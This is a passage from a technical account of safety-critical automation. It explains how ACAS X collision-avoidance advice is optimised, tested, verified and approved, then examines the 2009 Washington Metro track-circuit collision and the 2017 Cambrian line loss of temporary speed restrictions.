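This is the Bellman equation. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′ one second later. For each action, the computer adds the immediate cost to the average cost of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. It then keeps the action with the lowest total.

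In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. In the first situation, the chance of a collision is 0.02 without an alert and 0.002 with one. The expected penalty is therefore 0.02 without an alert and 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012 with one, so the table's entry is an alert. In the second situation, an alert would cut the chance of a collision from 0.008 to 0.001, an eightfold reduction. But the expected penalty is 0.011 with an alert and only 0.008 without one, so the entry is "no advisory".

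The designers set the penalty for an alert at 0.01, which means they accept up to 100 alerts for each collision prevented. In the first situation it takes about 56 alerts to prevent one collision, and in the second about 143. Someone has to choose the penalty, and the optimisation cannot show whether it is right.

One second earlier, the aircraft are equally likely to reach either situation. The cost of waiting is the average of the two best costs, (0.012 + 0.008) ÷ 2 = 0.010. If an immediate alert would leave a collision probability of 0.001, its total cost is 0.011. Waiting is slightly better because half the time no alert will be needed.

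The real method produces the same kind of delay. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, plotted the best actions for a simplified version of the problem. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same height, the best choice may be to wait and see which ends up above the other, since an early alert could be unnecessary or send the aircraft the wrong way. The result surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS II, which has no such delay.

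The full problem may need 10 million states. The possible paths through them outnumber the particles in the universe, but dynamic programming does not need to list the paths. Kochenderfer and colleagues, who developed the collision avoidance method at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, could compute the table in about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer, and it took up about 300 megabytes.

### Looking up the advice in flight

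The calculation treats the state as known, but in flight ACAS X has only imperfect measurements. About once a second, it combines them with models of sensor error and aircraft movement to estimate how likely each state is. It then weights the costs in the table by those probabilities.

Suppose the measurements leave a 50% chance that the aircraft are in the first situation above and a 50% chance that they are in the second. Alerting has an average cost of 0.0115 and waiting has an average cost of 0.014, so the system alerts. If the chance of the first situation is only 10%, the average costs are 0.0111 for alerting and 0.0092 for waiting, so the system waits. It switches from waiting to alerting when the chance of the first situation reaches about 27%. Better measurements can therefore prevent unnecessary alerts and make necessary ones earlier.

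ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, also uses the positions that other aircraft broadcast through a service known as ADS-B. A broadcast position can be wrong or deliberately false, so ACAS Xa checks it against its own radio interrogations before basing an advisory on it. If the check fails, the system relies on the interrogations instead.

During flight, ACAS Xa adds further penalties to those in the table, for matters such as closeness to the ground and coordination with the other aircraft, then selects the action with the lowest total. EUROCONTROL points out that the same inputs always produce the same advice, even though engineers used probabilities to calculate it.

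### Testing on simulated encounters

Near-collisions are so rare that comparing two systems by waiting for real ones would take too long, for the same reason that the 3/T bound makes rare failures slow to rule out. Engineers therefore use recorded radar data to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft approach one another. They draw many artificial encounters at random from the model and simulate each with and without the system, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

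The usual measure of success is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system ÷ probability without it

A ratio of 0% would mean that the system removed all the risk, and 100% that it made no difference. The numerator includes near-collisions that the system failed to prevent and any that it caused, for example by sending an aircraft into the path of another that would have passed safely.

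In an early comparison, Kochenderfer and colleagues obtained a risk ratio of 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS II, a reduction of about 46%. They give the improvement as 54%, but that appears to be the first figure divided by the second. In addition to using the encounter model, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts, simulated particular procedures with deliberate pilot and controller errors, and reused a set of encounters designed to stress TCAS.

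The replays and procedure tests mattered because most TCAS alerts in the United States came from normal, safe operations. Just over half occurred when two aircraft were flying 500 feet apart vertically under visual rules. In simulated encounters of that type, ACAS X cut alerts from 42,079 to 18,598. But for approaches to parallel runways, alerts rose from 7,580 to 10,363. The engineers had left parallel approaches out of the model they used to optimise the table, because such approaches carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. As a result, the optimisation did not account for the fact that aircraft normally fly side by side towards neighbouring runways.

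Experts reviewed the results, asked for changes and ran the tests again, over six rounds. This is a sensible way to design a system, but the results are weaker evidence of how well it performs, because a table adjusted until it does well on certain tests may do less well on new ones. Later studies of a more mature version are therefore more informative.

European analysts published such a study in 2022. EUROCONTROL reports that TCAS II version 7.1 had a risk ratio of 4.9%, while ACAS Xa achieved 4.2% against aircraft that did not broadcast their positions and 3.7% against aircraft that did, reducing risk by 16% to 24%. Over 12 million simulated flight hours, the number of resolution advisories fell from 1,624 to 638. FAA studies found a 20% safety improvement on a US encounter model and 65% fewer alerts on recorded US radar tracks.

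TCAS II was more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system, although the difference was small compared with ACAS Xa's overall gain. ACAS Xa also issued advisories in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. The missing alerts were all in encounters where the aircraft were converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety. Of the study's ten top-priority acceptability criteria, ACAS Xa met seven at least in part, fell at least partly outside the limits on two, and did not differ significantly from TCAS II on the last.

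Flight tests cannot produce these risk ratios, because distinguishing 4.9% from 4.2% with 95% confidence would require pilots to fly roughly 7,000 encounters with each system, all of which would end in a near-collision without the system. For the first flight test, planned for 2013, the FAA intended to install the new logic in an existing TCAS unit and fly it through prearranged encounters, some with real conflicts and some without. Keeping the old surveillance equipment would isolate the effect of the new logic. Such a test can show whether the software behaves in the air as it did in simulation and whether crews find its advice acceptable.

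### The assumed pilot

Simulating an advisory requires a model of how the pilot responds to it. Engineers also need a pilot model to compute the table, so a wrong assumption about pilots can affect both the advice and the test of that advice.

In the simplified version that Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted, the advice depends directly on how quickly the pilot is assumed to respond. They first assumed that a pilot always takes exactly five seconds. With fewer than five seconds left, the best action was then to issue no alert, because the pilot could not respond in time and the alert would only add a penalty. Later alerts became worthwhile when they allowed for immediate responses.

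Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that logic optimised for one fixed pilot response can become less safe when real pilots respond differently. They instead give the computer a range of possible responses, each with a probability. The developers of ACAS X adopted this approach and included a wide range of delays. ICAO also requires collision avoidance systems to monitor their own aircraft's vertical speed and, if the crew is not complying, to use the observed speed instead of a speed that assumes compliance.

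This should help most when a pilot does not follow the advice, and the European results are consistent with this. When one pilot did not follow the advisory, ACAS Xa reduced the risk by about 47% compared with TCAS II, a much larger reduction than when every pilot complied.

The main risk ratios of 4.2% and 3.7% were calculated on the assumption that pilots follow their advisories. But in EUROCONTROL's compliance study, only 55% of initial advisories were counted as correctly followed after eight seconds, even with a method that allowed for the time needed to change vertical direction.

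MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) calculated that TCAS II version 7.1 had a risk ratio of 1.59% when both crews responded and 9.61% when only one did. Suppose, very roughly, that each crew has an independent 55% chance of responding and that the risk is unchanged when neither does. The overall risk ratio is then about 25%, and four-fifths of it comes from encounters in which neither crew responds. If a better table cut the risk by 47% when only one crew responded, the overall ratio would fall only to about 23%.

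This calculation is too pessimistic, because it counts a late or gentle response as no response. It also combines European behaviour with American encounters. But it suggests that once the logic is this good, persuading pilots to follow advisories, or letting the autopilot fly them, could prevent more collisions than improving the table further.

### The assumed traffic

The encounter model matters as much as the pilot model. The same version of TCAS II has a risk ratio of 1.59% in Lincoln Laboratory's US study and 4.9% in the European one, in both cases with crews who respond. The laboratory noted that its new US model differed greatly from EUROCONTROL's and produced lower risk ratios but a higher overall rate of near-collisions. A low risk ratio therefore does not mean that the airspace is safe, because if the number of dangerous encounters doubles, so does the number of near-collisions,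 while the ratio stays the same.

Models may also leave out important combinations of aircraft and systems. According to a later MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, the first years of research dealt mainly with encounters between two aircraft, only one of which had a collision avoidance system. The laboratory then studied coordination between systems and encounters with several aircraft.

Recorded radar data describes past traffic, but the FAA wanted ACAS X partly because it expected traffic to change. Satellite navigation lets aircraft fly closer together, which would make TCAS II alert too often to be useful. An advantage of ACAS X over the old rules is that engineers can adapt it to new traffic patterns without rewriting the code. They recompute the table and load it onto aircraft, but somebody must first notice that the model no longer matches the traffic.

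That is a job for audit after use. To help with monitoring and investigation, ACAS Xa sends ground stations more detail about the type of each advisory than TCAS II does. But issuing fewer advisories also leaves fewer cases to study. In core European airspace, TCAS II issued an advisory about once every 7,250 flight hours. If the simulated reduction holds in service, ACAS Xa will issue one about every 18,000 hours. Analysts will then need about two and a half times as much flying to collect the same number of cases, and pilots will have even less experience of real advisories.

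### What the proofs cover

Simulation can test many encounters but never all of them. A mathematical proof can cover every encounter that meets its assumptions, including the infinitely many whose positions and speeds fall between those simulated.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues applied this approach to ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They used a hybrid model, which combines discrete decisions, such as issuing an advisory, with the continuous motion of aircraft. They identified the positions and speeds at which a given advisory is safe, and proved that it is safe under those conditions.

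*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their first safety theorem in roughly this form, where L is the condition that an advisory is safe:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The part before the arrow means that the aircraft start in a state satisfying L and some simple initial conditions. The brackets describe a repeating cycle. In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test ?L, or leaves the old one in place. The pilot then accelerates, and the aircraft move. The theorem establishes that no collision occurs, however many times the cycle repeats.

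The theorem covers only advice that passes the test ?L, so somebody has to check separately whether the entries in the ACAS X table pass it. Jeannin and colleagues compared their conditions with a version of the table then under development and found cases where the two conflicted.

Such a conflict does not prove that the aircraft would have collided. In this first model, an advisory counts as safe only if the crew will never need another one, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. The table also minimises expected cost, so it can accept a small collision risk to avoid an alert, as in the second situation of the invented example. The comparison gives engineers a list of states to examine, including some that random simulation might never have reached.

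The proof also depends on assumptions about people, including the pilot's reaction time. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) argued that existing analyses severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, which limited the analyses' practical guarantees. They instead treated the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft moves independently. Under the conditions they specify for three classes of model, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. This covers more kinds of encounter, but the table may not recommend that manoeuvre.

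*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) describes a third method, probabilistic verification, which calculates the chances of different outcomes in a model instead of estimating them from random trials. The researchers worked with the ACAS X team to choose tasks that would complement the team's own checks. They found existing tools inadequate and built their own. Their results avoid sampling error but still depend on the probabilities in the model.

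### What the approvals establish

RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the performance standard for ACAS Xa in 2018. RTCA's version is DO-385, since revised as DO-385A. Manufacturers must meet the standard before an authority will certify their equipment. The system's inputs fully determine its output, so an assessor can confirm that a manufacturer built the specified system by giving a unit known inputs and checking its output. Judging whether the specified advice is good enough requires the simulations and proofs behind it.

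The FAA accepted ACAS Xa under its equipment standard TSO-C219, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. ICAO recognised it as an alternative to TCAS II in November 2022, and European rules have allowed it since March 2025. The other members of the ACAS X family are at different stages:

| Variant | Intended use | RTCA standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xa | Airliners and other large aircraft | DO-385A | Approved in the US and Europe |
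| Xo | Optional addition to Xa for operations such as parallel approaches | DO-385A | Approved in Europe, but without operating rules in April 2025 |
| Xu | Larger unmanned aircraft | DO-386 | Not approved in Europe in April 2025 |
| sXu | Small unmanned aircraft | DO-396 | Not approved in Europe in April 2025 |
| Xr | Helicopters | Unfinished in early 2026 | In development |
| Xp | Light aircraft | None | Possible future system |

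The official documents establish that operators may use ACAS Xa, but they do not confirm that any airline does. The federation describes the system as already in the field and replacing TCAS II as airlines renew their avionics. In April 2025, however, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and the supply of equipment was uncertain. In 2026, the House Armed Services Committee described a bill under which an FAA committee would consider whether to require ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The FAA committee would also have to take account of expected changes to the standard.

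Helicopters will get their version of the system, ACAS Xr, later. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, asked RTCA to finish the ACAS Xr standard and asked the FAA to require the system on helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports once the standard is published. A bill summarised by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would require it on selected civil helicopters in that airspace.

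ACAS Xa, which authorities have approved, takes its advice from a table computed by dynamic programming from a model that engineers specified. Popular accounts blur this point. For example, MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, loosely describes the whole family as using machine learning. The confusion is understandable because researchers have separately trained neural networks to imitate tables for the unmanned version, mainly to save memory, and those networks have become a popular test case for verification software. But a network only approximates its table and may give different advice in some states. Proofs about these networks are therefore not evidence for the advice in ACAS Xa, and its approval sets no precedent for certifying a neural network.

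## A fail-safe system that failed: the Washington Metro collision of 2009

ACAS X is designed to allow a small risk of collision in exchange for fewer unnecessary alerts. Railway engineers traditionally follow the stricter principle that signalling equipment should be fail-safe, so that trains stop when a part breaks. The equipment at Bad Aibling behaved that way, and the danger came from the override. In the 2009 Washington Metro collision, the train control system failed to detect a stationary train and, without anyone overriding it, commanded the next train to accelerate to 55 mph.

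### How a track circuit detects a train

The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) opened its first line, the Red Line, in 1976. Its network has about 3,000 track circuits, which are electrically separate sections of track between 39 and 1,565 feet long. A transmitter at one end of each section sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. A strong enough signal holds up a relay, an electromagnetic switch, which indicates that the section is vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert, or "shunt", the signal before it reaches the receiver. The relay then drops, indicating that the section is occupied.

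If a wire breaks or the transmitter loses power, the signal stops and the relay drops. An empty section then appears occupied, as it does when an axle counter miscounts, and trains wait. Engineers regarded the design as fail-safe because most ordinary faults stop the signal.

Automatic train control uses these detections to set speed limits. Its protection equipment calculates each train's limit from the state of the track ahead and sends it to the train through the rails, but only in sections that appear occupied. Under a second fail-safe rule, a train that receives no limit treats its limit as zero and brakes.

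Automatic train operation is a separate function that accelerates the train, keeps its speed within the limit and stops it at the platform. An operator can switch it off and drive by hand, but the protection equipment still enforces the speed limit unless someone disables that too.

The protection equipment used only the current state of the track circuits. If the circuit in one section stopped detecting a train and the circuit in the next section did not detect it, the equipment treated the track as empty.

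### The collision near Fort Totten

The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) reconstructs the accident of 22 June 2009. That afternoon, six-car train 214 was heading for Fort Totten station close behind another train. Its operator was driving manually, against the rules for rush hour, because he did not trust the automatic system to stop the train at the right place on the platform. He had slowed for the train ahead, so he entered the 738-foot track circuit B2-304 at about 25 mph, although his limit just before it was 45 mph.

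Track circuit B2-304 had missed almost every train for five days. The earlier trains lost their speed commands and began to brake, but they coasted into the next circuit, which detected them, and then carried on. Train 214 also braked under the second fail-safe rule, but it was only about 450 feet long and was moving slowly, so it stopped with its whole length inside the faulty circuit, where the system could not detect it. The operator saw a speed limit of zero and assumed that he was too close to the train ahead.

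Train 112 was running automatically behind train 214. Its speed limit had dropped to zero at 4:56:41 p.m., while train 214 was still partly in a working circuit, and train 112 stopped about 22 seconds later. At 4:57:20 the limit returned to 55 mph, and the train began to accelerate. Its operator had just told passengers that there was a train ahead and that they would be moving shortly, so she expected this.

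A curve and a fence hid the stopped train. In later tests, investigators could see part of it from about 1,180 feet and all of it from 470 feet. If the operator had braked the moment it came fully into view, she would still have hit it at about 24 mph. If she had braked three seconds later, she would have hit it at 44 mph. She did press the emergency brake, but the trains collided at about 49 mph. She and eight passengers died, and 52 people went to hospital.

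The braking figures imply that the train needed a little under 600 feet to stop from 55 mph, so emergency braking at the first partial glimpse could have prevented the collision. But in the nine seconds or so between that glimpse and the full view, the operator would have had to realise that the other train was stationary and that her own would not brake by itself. The NTSB cited research showing that people who monitor a highly dependable system are likely to miss its failures.

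### Where the false signal came from

The electronics for B2-304 were in metal racks in a control room at Fort Totten. The modules were a 1970s design by General Railway Signal, later acquired by Alstom. Transistors in the transmitter were producing unwanted pulses, a fault called parasitic oscillation. The pulses reached the receiver through the metal rack and the shared power supply, without passing through the rails. Because they matched the timing of the coded signal, the receiver accepted them as genuine and the relay stayed up, whether or not a train was present. The fail-safe design guarded against loss of the signal but not against a false signal, so the result was a wrong-side failure.

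On the night of 16 June, a crew replaced one of the circuit's impedance bonds, the devices that connect the electronics to the rails. The new bond came from a different manufacturer, and the crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% before the relay would pick up. When investigators later tested the circuit, it failed to detect trains at 55% power but worked at 30% and 60%. WMATA had also planned to replace the old modules during the week of the accident.

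Age does not fully explain the fault, because amplifiers of this type are prone to oscillate. The manufacturer knew of earlier cases of a different, continuous kind of oscillation, but considered them harmless. The NTSB criticised the company for not providing a maintenance plan that would have revealed false signals. WMATA's own assurance was incomplete too, because its 1980 fault tree, a consultant's diagram of the events that could lead to a collision, omitted failures inside the train control equipment. After the accident, technicians tested 1,482 circuits and found 82 with the same kind of oscillation as B2-304. In eight, the oscillation was strong enough to need correction.

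### The warning at Rosslyn

The same kind of failure had nearly caused two collisions four years earlier, in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn. On 7 June 2005 a controller misrouted a train, and others queued behind it. One of them stopped inside a 900-foot track circuit that failed to detect it. The operator of the next train saw that his train was not slowing down, pressed the stop button and halted about 50 feet short of the one ahead. When the queue moved up, his train stopped in the same circuit, and the operator behind him made an emergency stop about 20 feet away.

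About an hour and a half later, an engineer who was dealing with another fault overheard someone mention the emergency stop. He and two colleagues checked the recorded data, found that the circuit had failed to detect the trains, and immediately restricted that stretch of track to one train at a time. They suspected a short between two cables, but the fault disappeared when they cut a tie holding the cables together. WMATA replaced every component without establishing the cause.

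One engineer had kept the old modules in his office. When investigators tested them in 2009, they found parasitic oscillation like that at Fort Totten. Records showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988, the earliest date for which data survived.

The engineers did not know the cause, but they developed two ways of catching the fault. Technicians check a track circuit by laying a shunt, a wire that imitates an axle, across the rails and seeing whether the relay drops. WMATA's 1982 procedure required this test at only one position, ten feet from the transmitter. The Rosslyn circuit had worked near its ends but not in the middle, so a bulletin issued 12 days after the near-collisions required a test in the middle too. A 2006 bulletin required tests at three positions on circuits that combined parts from two manufacturers, as B2-304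 later did.

The engineers also wrote software, the loss-of-shunt tool, to search the records for trains that the track circuits had stopped detecting. Even a short train of four cars takes about three and a half seconds to travel its own length at 59 mph, then the speed limit on the Red Line. If a circuit showed vacant less than three seconds after a train reached the next one, it had probably stopped detecting the train too early.

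### A lesson that did not become routine

In June 2009 technicians were still using the 1982 procedure. Their test form had boxes for the two ends of a circuit but none for the middle. WMATA had drafted a new procedure with three shunts in December 2008 but had not approved it. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew of the test developed after Rosslyn, although they had 6 to 23 years' service. Staff were supposed to sign for each bulletin, but WMATA kept the signature sheets for only two years, so it could not establish who had received the bulletins.

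The leader of the crew that replaced the impedance bond said she had tested B2-304 in three places, by personal preference, and that it had passed. The circuit behaved so erratically that the recorded data could not confirm her account. Maintenance technicians who inspected it soon afterwards used a single shunt near the transmitter, the only position where investigators later found that the circuit reliably detected a shunt, so it passed. The NTSB concluded that the test developed after Rosslyn would have revealed the fault. That is probably right, but if the crew leader's account is accurate, even a test in three places could miss the fault on a given night.

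The engineers had recommended running the loss-of-shunt tool once a month on three hours of peak traffic. Some managers said that staff ran it monthly or even weekly, but WMATA could not produce records of this. A monthly check would probably have missed the fault in B2-304 anyway. The circuit had been failing to detect trains for only five days, so there was about a one in six chance that a check would have fallen in that period.

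It should have caught another circuit near Fort Totten, B1-245, which repeatedly failed to detect trains from December 2007. Technicians adjusted the circuit, replaced parts and retested it several times over the next 16 months, but the failures continued until WMATA replaced the old modules in August 2009. Following up those results earlier might have led engineers to the modules before the accident.

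### A signal buried among others

The control centre's computer raised an alarm whenever a track circuit's state did not fit the pattern of trains around it. According to the NTSB, it raised about 5,000 alarms a week for circuits that appeared occupied without a train and about 3,000 for circuits that appeared vacant when they should not have. Together, these averaged one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 circuits produced most of the alarms. WMATA classed them as minor, so if no controller responded within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted them itself. The NTSB could not establish what controllers were supposed to do about them.

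Faulty circuits also created more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week on the controllers' screens. To clear these away, the software deleted a train if every sign of it disappeared for 30 seconds. It would also delete a real train that had stopped inside a failed circuit.

The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the collision coming. Controllers had to act on some warnings within seconds, but these alarms were mainly useful to maintenance staff, who could have studied them over hours or days. More than 1,000 trains crossed circuit B2-304 between the replacement of the bond and the accident. If nearly all of them set off an alarm, a simple weekly count for each circuit would have put B2-304 far above the others. Even the 100 worst circuits averaged only about 30 such alarms a week.

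### Nobody charged with joining the evidence

Several groups of staff each had part of the evidence. The installation crew knew that circuit B2-304 was "bobbing", or switching between occupied and vacant with no train present. They watched two trains pass and believed that the circuit had detected both, although data later showed that it had missed the first. They reported the bobbing and went off duty. The maintenance desk opened a work order that morning, but the technicians who next inspected the circuit did not know about the order. They also saw the bobbing, but did not report it because it stopped while they investigated.

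Managers never saw this work order because they reviewed a list of incident tickets, and it had no ticket. Nobody acted on it before the accident, although staff completed 48 other work orders in those five days, most of them for faults that prevented controllers from setting routes. "The mentality now is move trains," the installation crew's supervisor told investigators. That priority is dangerous in signalling because a track circuit that wrongly shows vacant lets trains keep running, so it attracts less attention than one that wrongly shows occupied and delays them.

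A strong safety department might have put the evidence together, but WMATA had reorganised its safety department six times since 2005 and had employed four chief safety officers since 2007. After the accident, the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which funds public transport, found that no single person or office at WMATA was responsible for identifying hazards.

Outside oversight was also weak. The Tri-State Oversight Committee, formed by Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia, had one full-time member and needed WMATA's permission to enter its property. It could ask for corrective action but not compel it. In February 2010, 48 of its corrective action plans were still open, including two that dated from Rosslyn. The FTA had no authority to set or enforce safety standards for the network.

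WMATA needed to filter alarms better, add the new shunt test to the technicians' procedure, tell managers about the open work order, and give someone the authority to stop trains when the evidence pointed to danger. It needed all of these changes because fixing one problem would not have fixed the others.

### Manual driving and stronger oversight

After the accident, WMATA ordered operators to drive every train by hand until it could be sure of the train control system. Engineers began reviewing the loss-of-shunt results twice a day and wrote a test for parasitic oscillation. The NTSB asked WMATA to remove all modules of the faulty type and develop a system that would check for lost trains in real time and raise an alert.

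In December 2009 the US transportation secretary sent Congress a bill to let the FTA set and enforce safety standards, and to make state oversight agencies financially independent of the networks they supervise. Congress gave the FTA safety powers in 2012. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC) later replaced the Tri-State committee and can issue binding orders. In February 2024, for example, WMSC ordered WMATA to improve the training of staff who certify train operators.

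### The return of automatic operation

WMATA restored automatic operation in stages, and WMSC had to agree to each one. The commission reviewed WMATA's safety certification for the Red Line in depth and concurred on 9 December 2024 that WMATA had completed it. The approval also covered a return to the line's higher design speeds. Automatic trains began carrying passengers on 15 December, with an operator always in the cab, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA to begin first phase of automatic train operation on Red Line*.

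Some trains overran their stopping points on the first day, a few by as little as a foot (Trains, *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns*). Overruns then increased, and WMATA introduced countermeasures on 31 December. On 13 January, a WMSC inspector made an unannounced visit to Union Station to see whether trains were stopping at the correct marker (WMSC, *ATO Operation, Train Operations, and Station Berthing*, 2025). Three weeks later, WMSC made another unannounced inspection, this time at an operators' training class, to check that the countermeasures were in place (WMSC, *ATO Training Inspection*, 2025).

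Because of the overruns, the commission refused in April 2025 to let WMATA extend automatic operation to other lines. It approved the Green and Yellow Lines in May (WTOP, *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines*, 2025). Tests there produced 37% fewer overruns than the Red Line tests (Leon, *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines for the first time*, 2025). It is hard to know how much of that improvement came from the countermeasures without the number of station stops on each line. The Blue, Orange and Silver Lines followed on 15 June.

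This was graduated authority in practice. A station overrun is usually a minor problem, because it may leave some doors beyond the platform but does not cause trains to collide. WMSC still treated the overruns as evidence of how well the system was working, and waited for an improvement before allowing more lines to use it.

### What manual driving cost and what it protected

Train operators sometimes pass red signals when driving manually. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Events Presented at May 13 2025 Public Meeting* (2025) counts 42 overruns since January 2021, nearly ten a year. The count includes maintenance vehicles and movements in rail yards, so automatic operation would have prevented only some of them.

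Manual driving also allowed a more serious lapse. On 14 November 2024 two operators in turn drove a passenger train without noticing that its automatic protection was disabled. The first drove the whole length of the Blue Line without it, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection Safety Event at Addison Road Station* (2025). The operators would probably have discovered the problem at once in automatic mode, because the train then takes its speed limits from the protection equipment.

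In June 2025 WMATA said that automatic trains had passed no red signals since December (Mass Transit, *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system*, 2025). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because for most of those six months only the Red Line ran automatically. If that line had accounted for a sixth of the earlier overruns, WMATA could have expected about 0.8 overruns on it in six months of manual driving, with about a 45% chance of none.

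The effect on journey times is clearer, but automatic driving accounts for only part of it. WMATA said that end-to-end trips on the Red Line had become eight minutes shorter. Its *Rail Operations and Safety Update* had earlier estimated that automatic operation would save at most 2.2 minutes and let the authority run the service with two fewer trains. Higher speeds and automatic doors were expected to provide much of the remaining saving.

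Manual driving had these drawbacks and gave little protection from the fault that caused the collision. Train 214 was under manual control, and B2-304 still failed to detect it. The operator of train 112 would have received the same 55 mph limit if she had been driving by hand. She might have accelerated more gently or watched the track more closely, but the operators at Rosslyn had stopped in time while their trains were running automatically. Manual driving was a sensible precaution while engineers were finding out how many circuits were faulty. After that, safety depended much more on replacing the old modules and checking the data every day. Fifteen years was too long to keep the precaution on those grounds alone, although WMATA also had other safety problems.

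Randy Clarke, WMATA's general manager, has said that the restored automation has nothing to do with the 2009 failure, according to Infobae's *Algunos sistemas de transporte público de EEUU están considerando operar trenes* (2026). He is right that automatic driving did not cause the collision, but automatic trains still rely on track detection to determine when to stop, so the condition of the detection equipment matters as much as it did then.

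It will matter more if WMATA removes operators from the cab, which it is considering for the Red Line from 2033. In April 2026 its board approved a $913 million plan for the line that includes platform doors and radio-based signalling. The operators' union called the move to driverless trains premature and wanted WMATA to deal with about $15 billion of repairs first (Ryan, 2026, *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line*). The union has an interest in its members' jobs, but its point about maintenance is serious after Fort Totten.

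FOX 5 DC's *WMATA to vote on budget plan that includes Red Line automation* (2026) reports that, according to WMSC, driverless operation would have to complete safety certification before carrying passengers. At Rosslyn, two operators prevented collisions because they could see the train in front. To replace that protection, WMATA would need an independent way to detect a train that the main system has lost, and evidence that it works in service.

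## Missing speed limits on the Cambrian line, 2017

On the morning of 20 October 2017, the signalling system on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales failed to send trains their temporary speed limits. One train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The signallers had followed their procedure the night before, and their screen, which was out of date, showed all the limits as in force.

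### How ERTMS brings speed limits into the cab

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli. Their owner, Network Rail, used them for the British trial of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which came fully into service there in March 2011. ERTMS replaces lineside signals with a screen in the driver's cab. A computer called the radio block centre, in the control centre at Machynlleth, sends each train a movement authority by radio. This gives the train permission to travel along a specified stretch of line and sets the maximum speeds there. The computer calculates the movement authority from the track layout, gradients, speed limits and the train's position, which equipment on the train determines by reading transponders between the rails. The driver sees a speedometer with the highest permitted speed marked, and equipment on the train supervises its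 speed automatically.

Temporary speed restrictions reach the driver in the same way. On a conventional British line, signs beside the track mark them, and magnets between the rails set off a warning in the cab. The Cambrian lines have no such signs, because the screen should show the lower limit. If a restriction is missing from the screen, nothing beside the track shows it, but drivers must still read about restrictions in a weekly notice and report any that do not appear. Signallers cannot see the driver's screen, so they depend on a display of their own.

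In October 2017 there were seven temporary speed restrictions, all on the coast line between Dovey Junction and Pwllheli. They slowed trains near level crossings where people would otherwise have had too little warning. If someone at a crossing can see 200 metres along the track, she has 24 seconds to get across before a train at 30 km/h reaches her, but only nine seconds if the train is travelling at 80 km/h.

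Signallers entered these restrictions at a terminal of a separate computer system called GEST, short for the French *poste de gestion des signalisations temporaires*. The GEST server passed them to the radio block centre, which reported back which restrictions it held. The terminal then marked each restriction with flags on a map of the line. Green flags meant the radio block centre had the restriction, and red flags meant something had gone wrong.

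### The restart and the morning trains

In *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch traced the failure to the previous evening. Just after 23:00, equipment on a train at Machynlleth station requested part of a movement authority that it had already released for another train. The radio block centre restarted in response. Its programmers had intended it to do this in situations they had not foreseen, because a controlled restart is safer than carrying on. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year.

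Each restart of the radio block centre erased the temporary speed restrictions, because the centre kept them in volatile memory rather than in the non-volatile memory it used for permanent speed limits. GEST therefore had to send the temporary restrictions again after each restart, and this time it sent none.

Before letting trains move, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on the GEST terminal with a printed list beside it. If the two matched, they could click a button to unlock the radio block centre. The software should have disabled the button if the radio block centre's data differed from what signallers had entered. That night the terminal showed every restriction as applied, with green flags, and the button worked. Trains started moving again at about 23:19.

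Three trains ran along the coast the next morning without their drivers reporting a problem. The fourth, the 08:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, passed through the 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at roughly 80 km/h at about 10:02, and its driver reported a fault in the information on his screen. A technician then found that no train was receiving any temporary speed restrictions.

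That restriction had been in place since 2014, although industry standards normally limit temporary restrictions to six months. Network Rail had kept all seven while it planned to close or upgrade the crossings. If it had made them permanent, they would have been in the non-volatile memory and the restart would not have erased them.

### How the software failed

Engineers at the supplier, Ansaldo STS (later part of Hitachi), had so little of the original design information that they had to work out how GEST operated from the software. They built a replica in France of the Machynlleth system and reproduced the failure in August 2018, ten months after the incident, according to RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018).

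The GEST server ran several small programs, or threads, side by side. One exchanged data with the radio block centre and another with the signallers' terminal. A third, the Operation thread, linked them. It passed restrictions to the radio block centre, compared what came back with what the signallers had entered, and supplied the result for the terminal to display.

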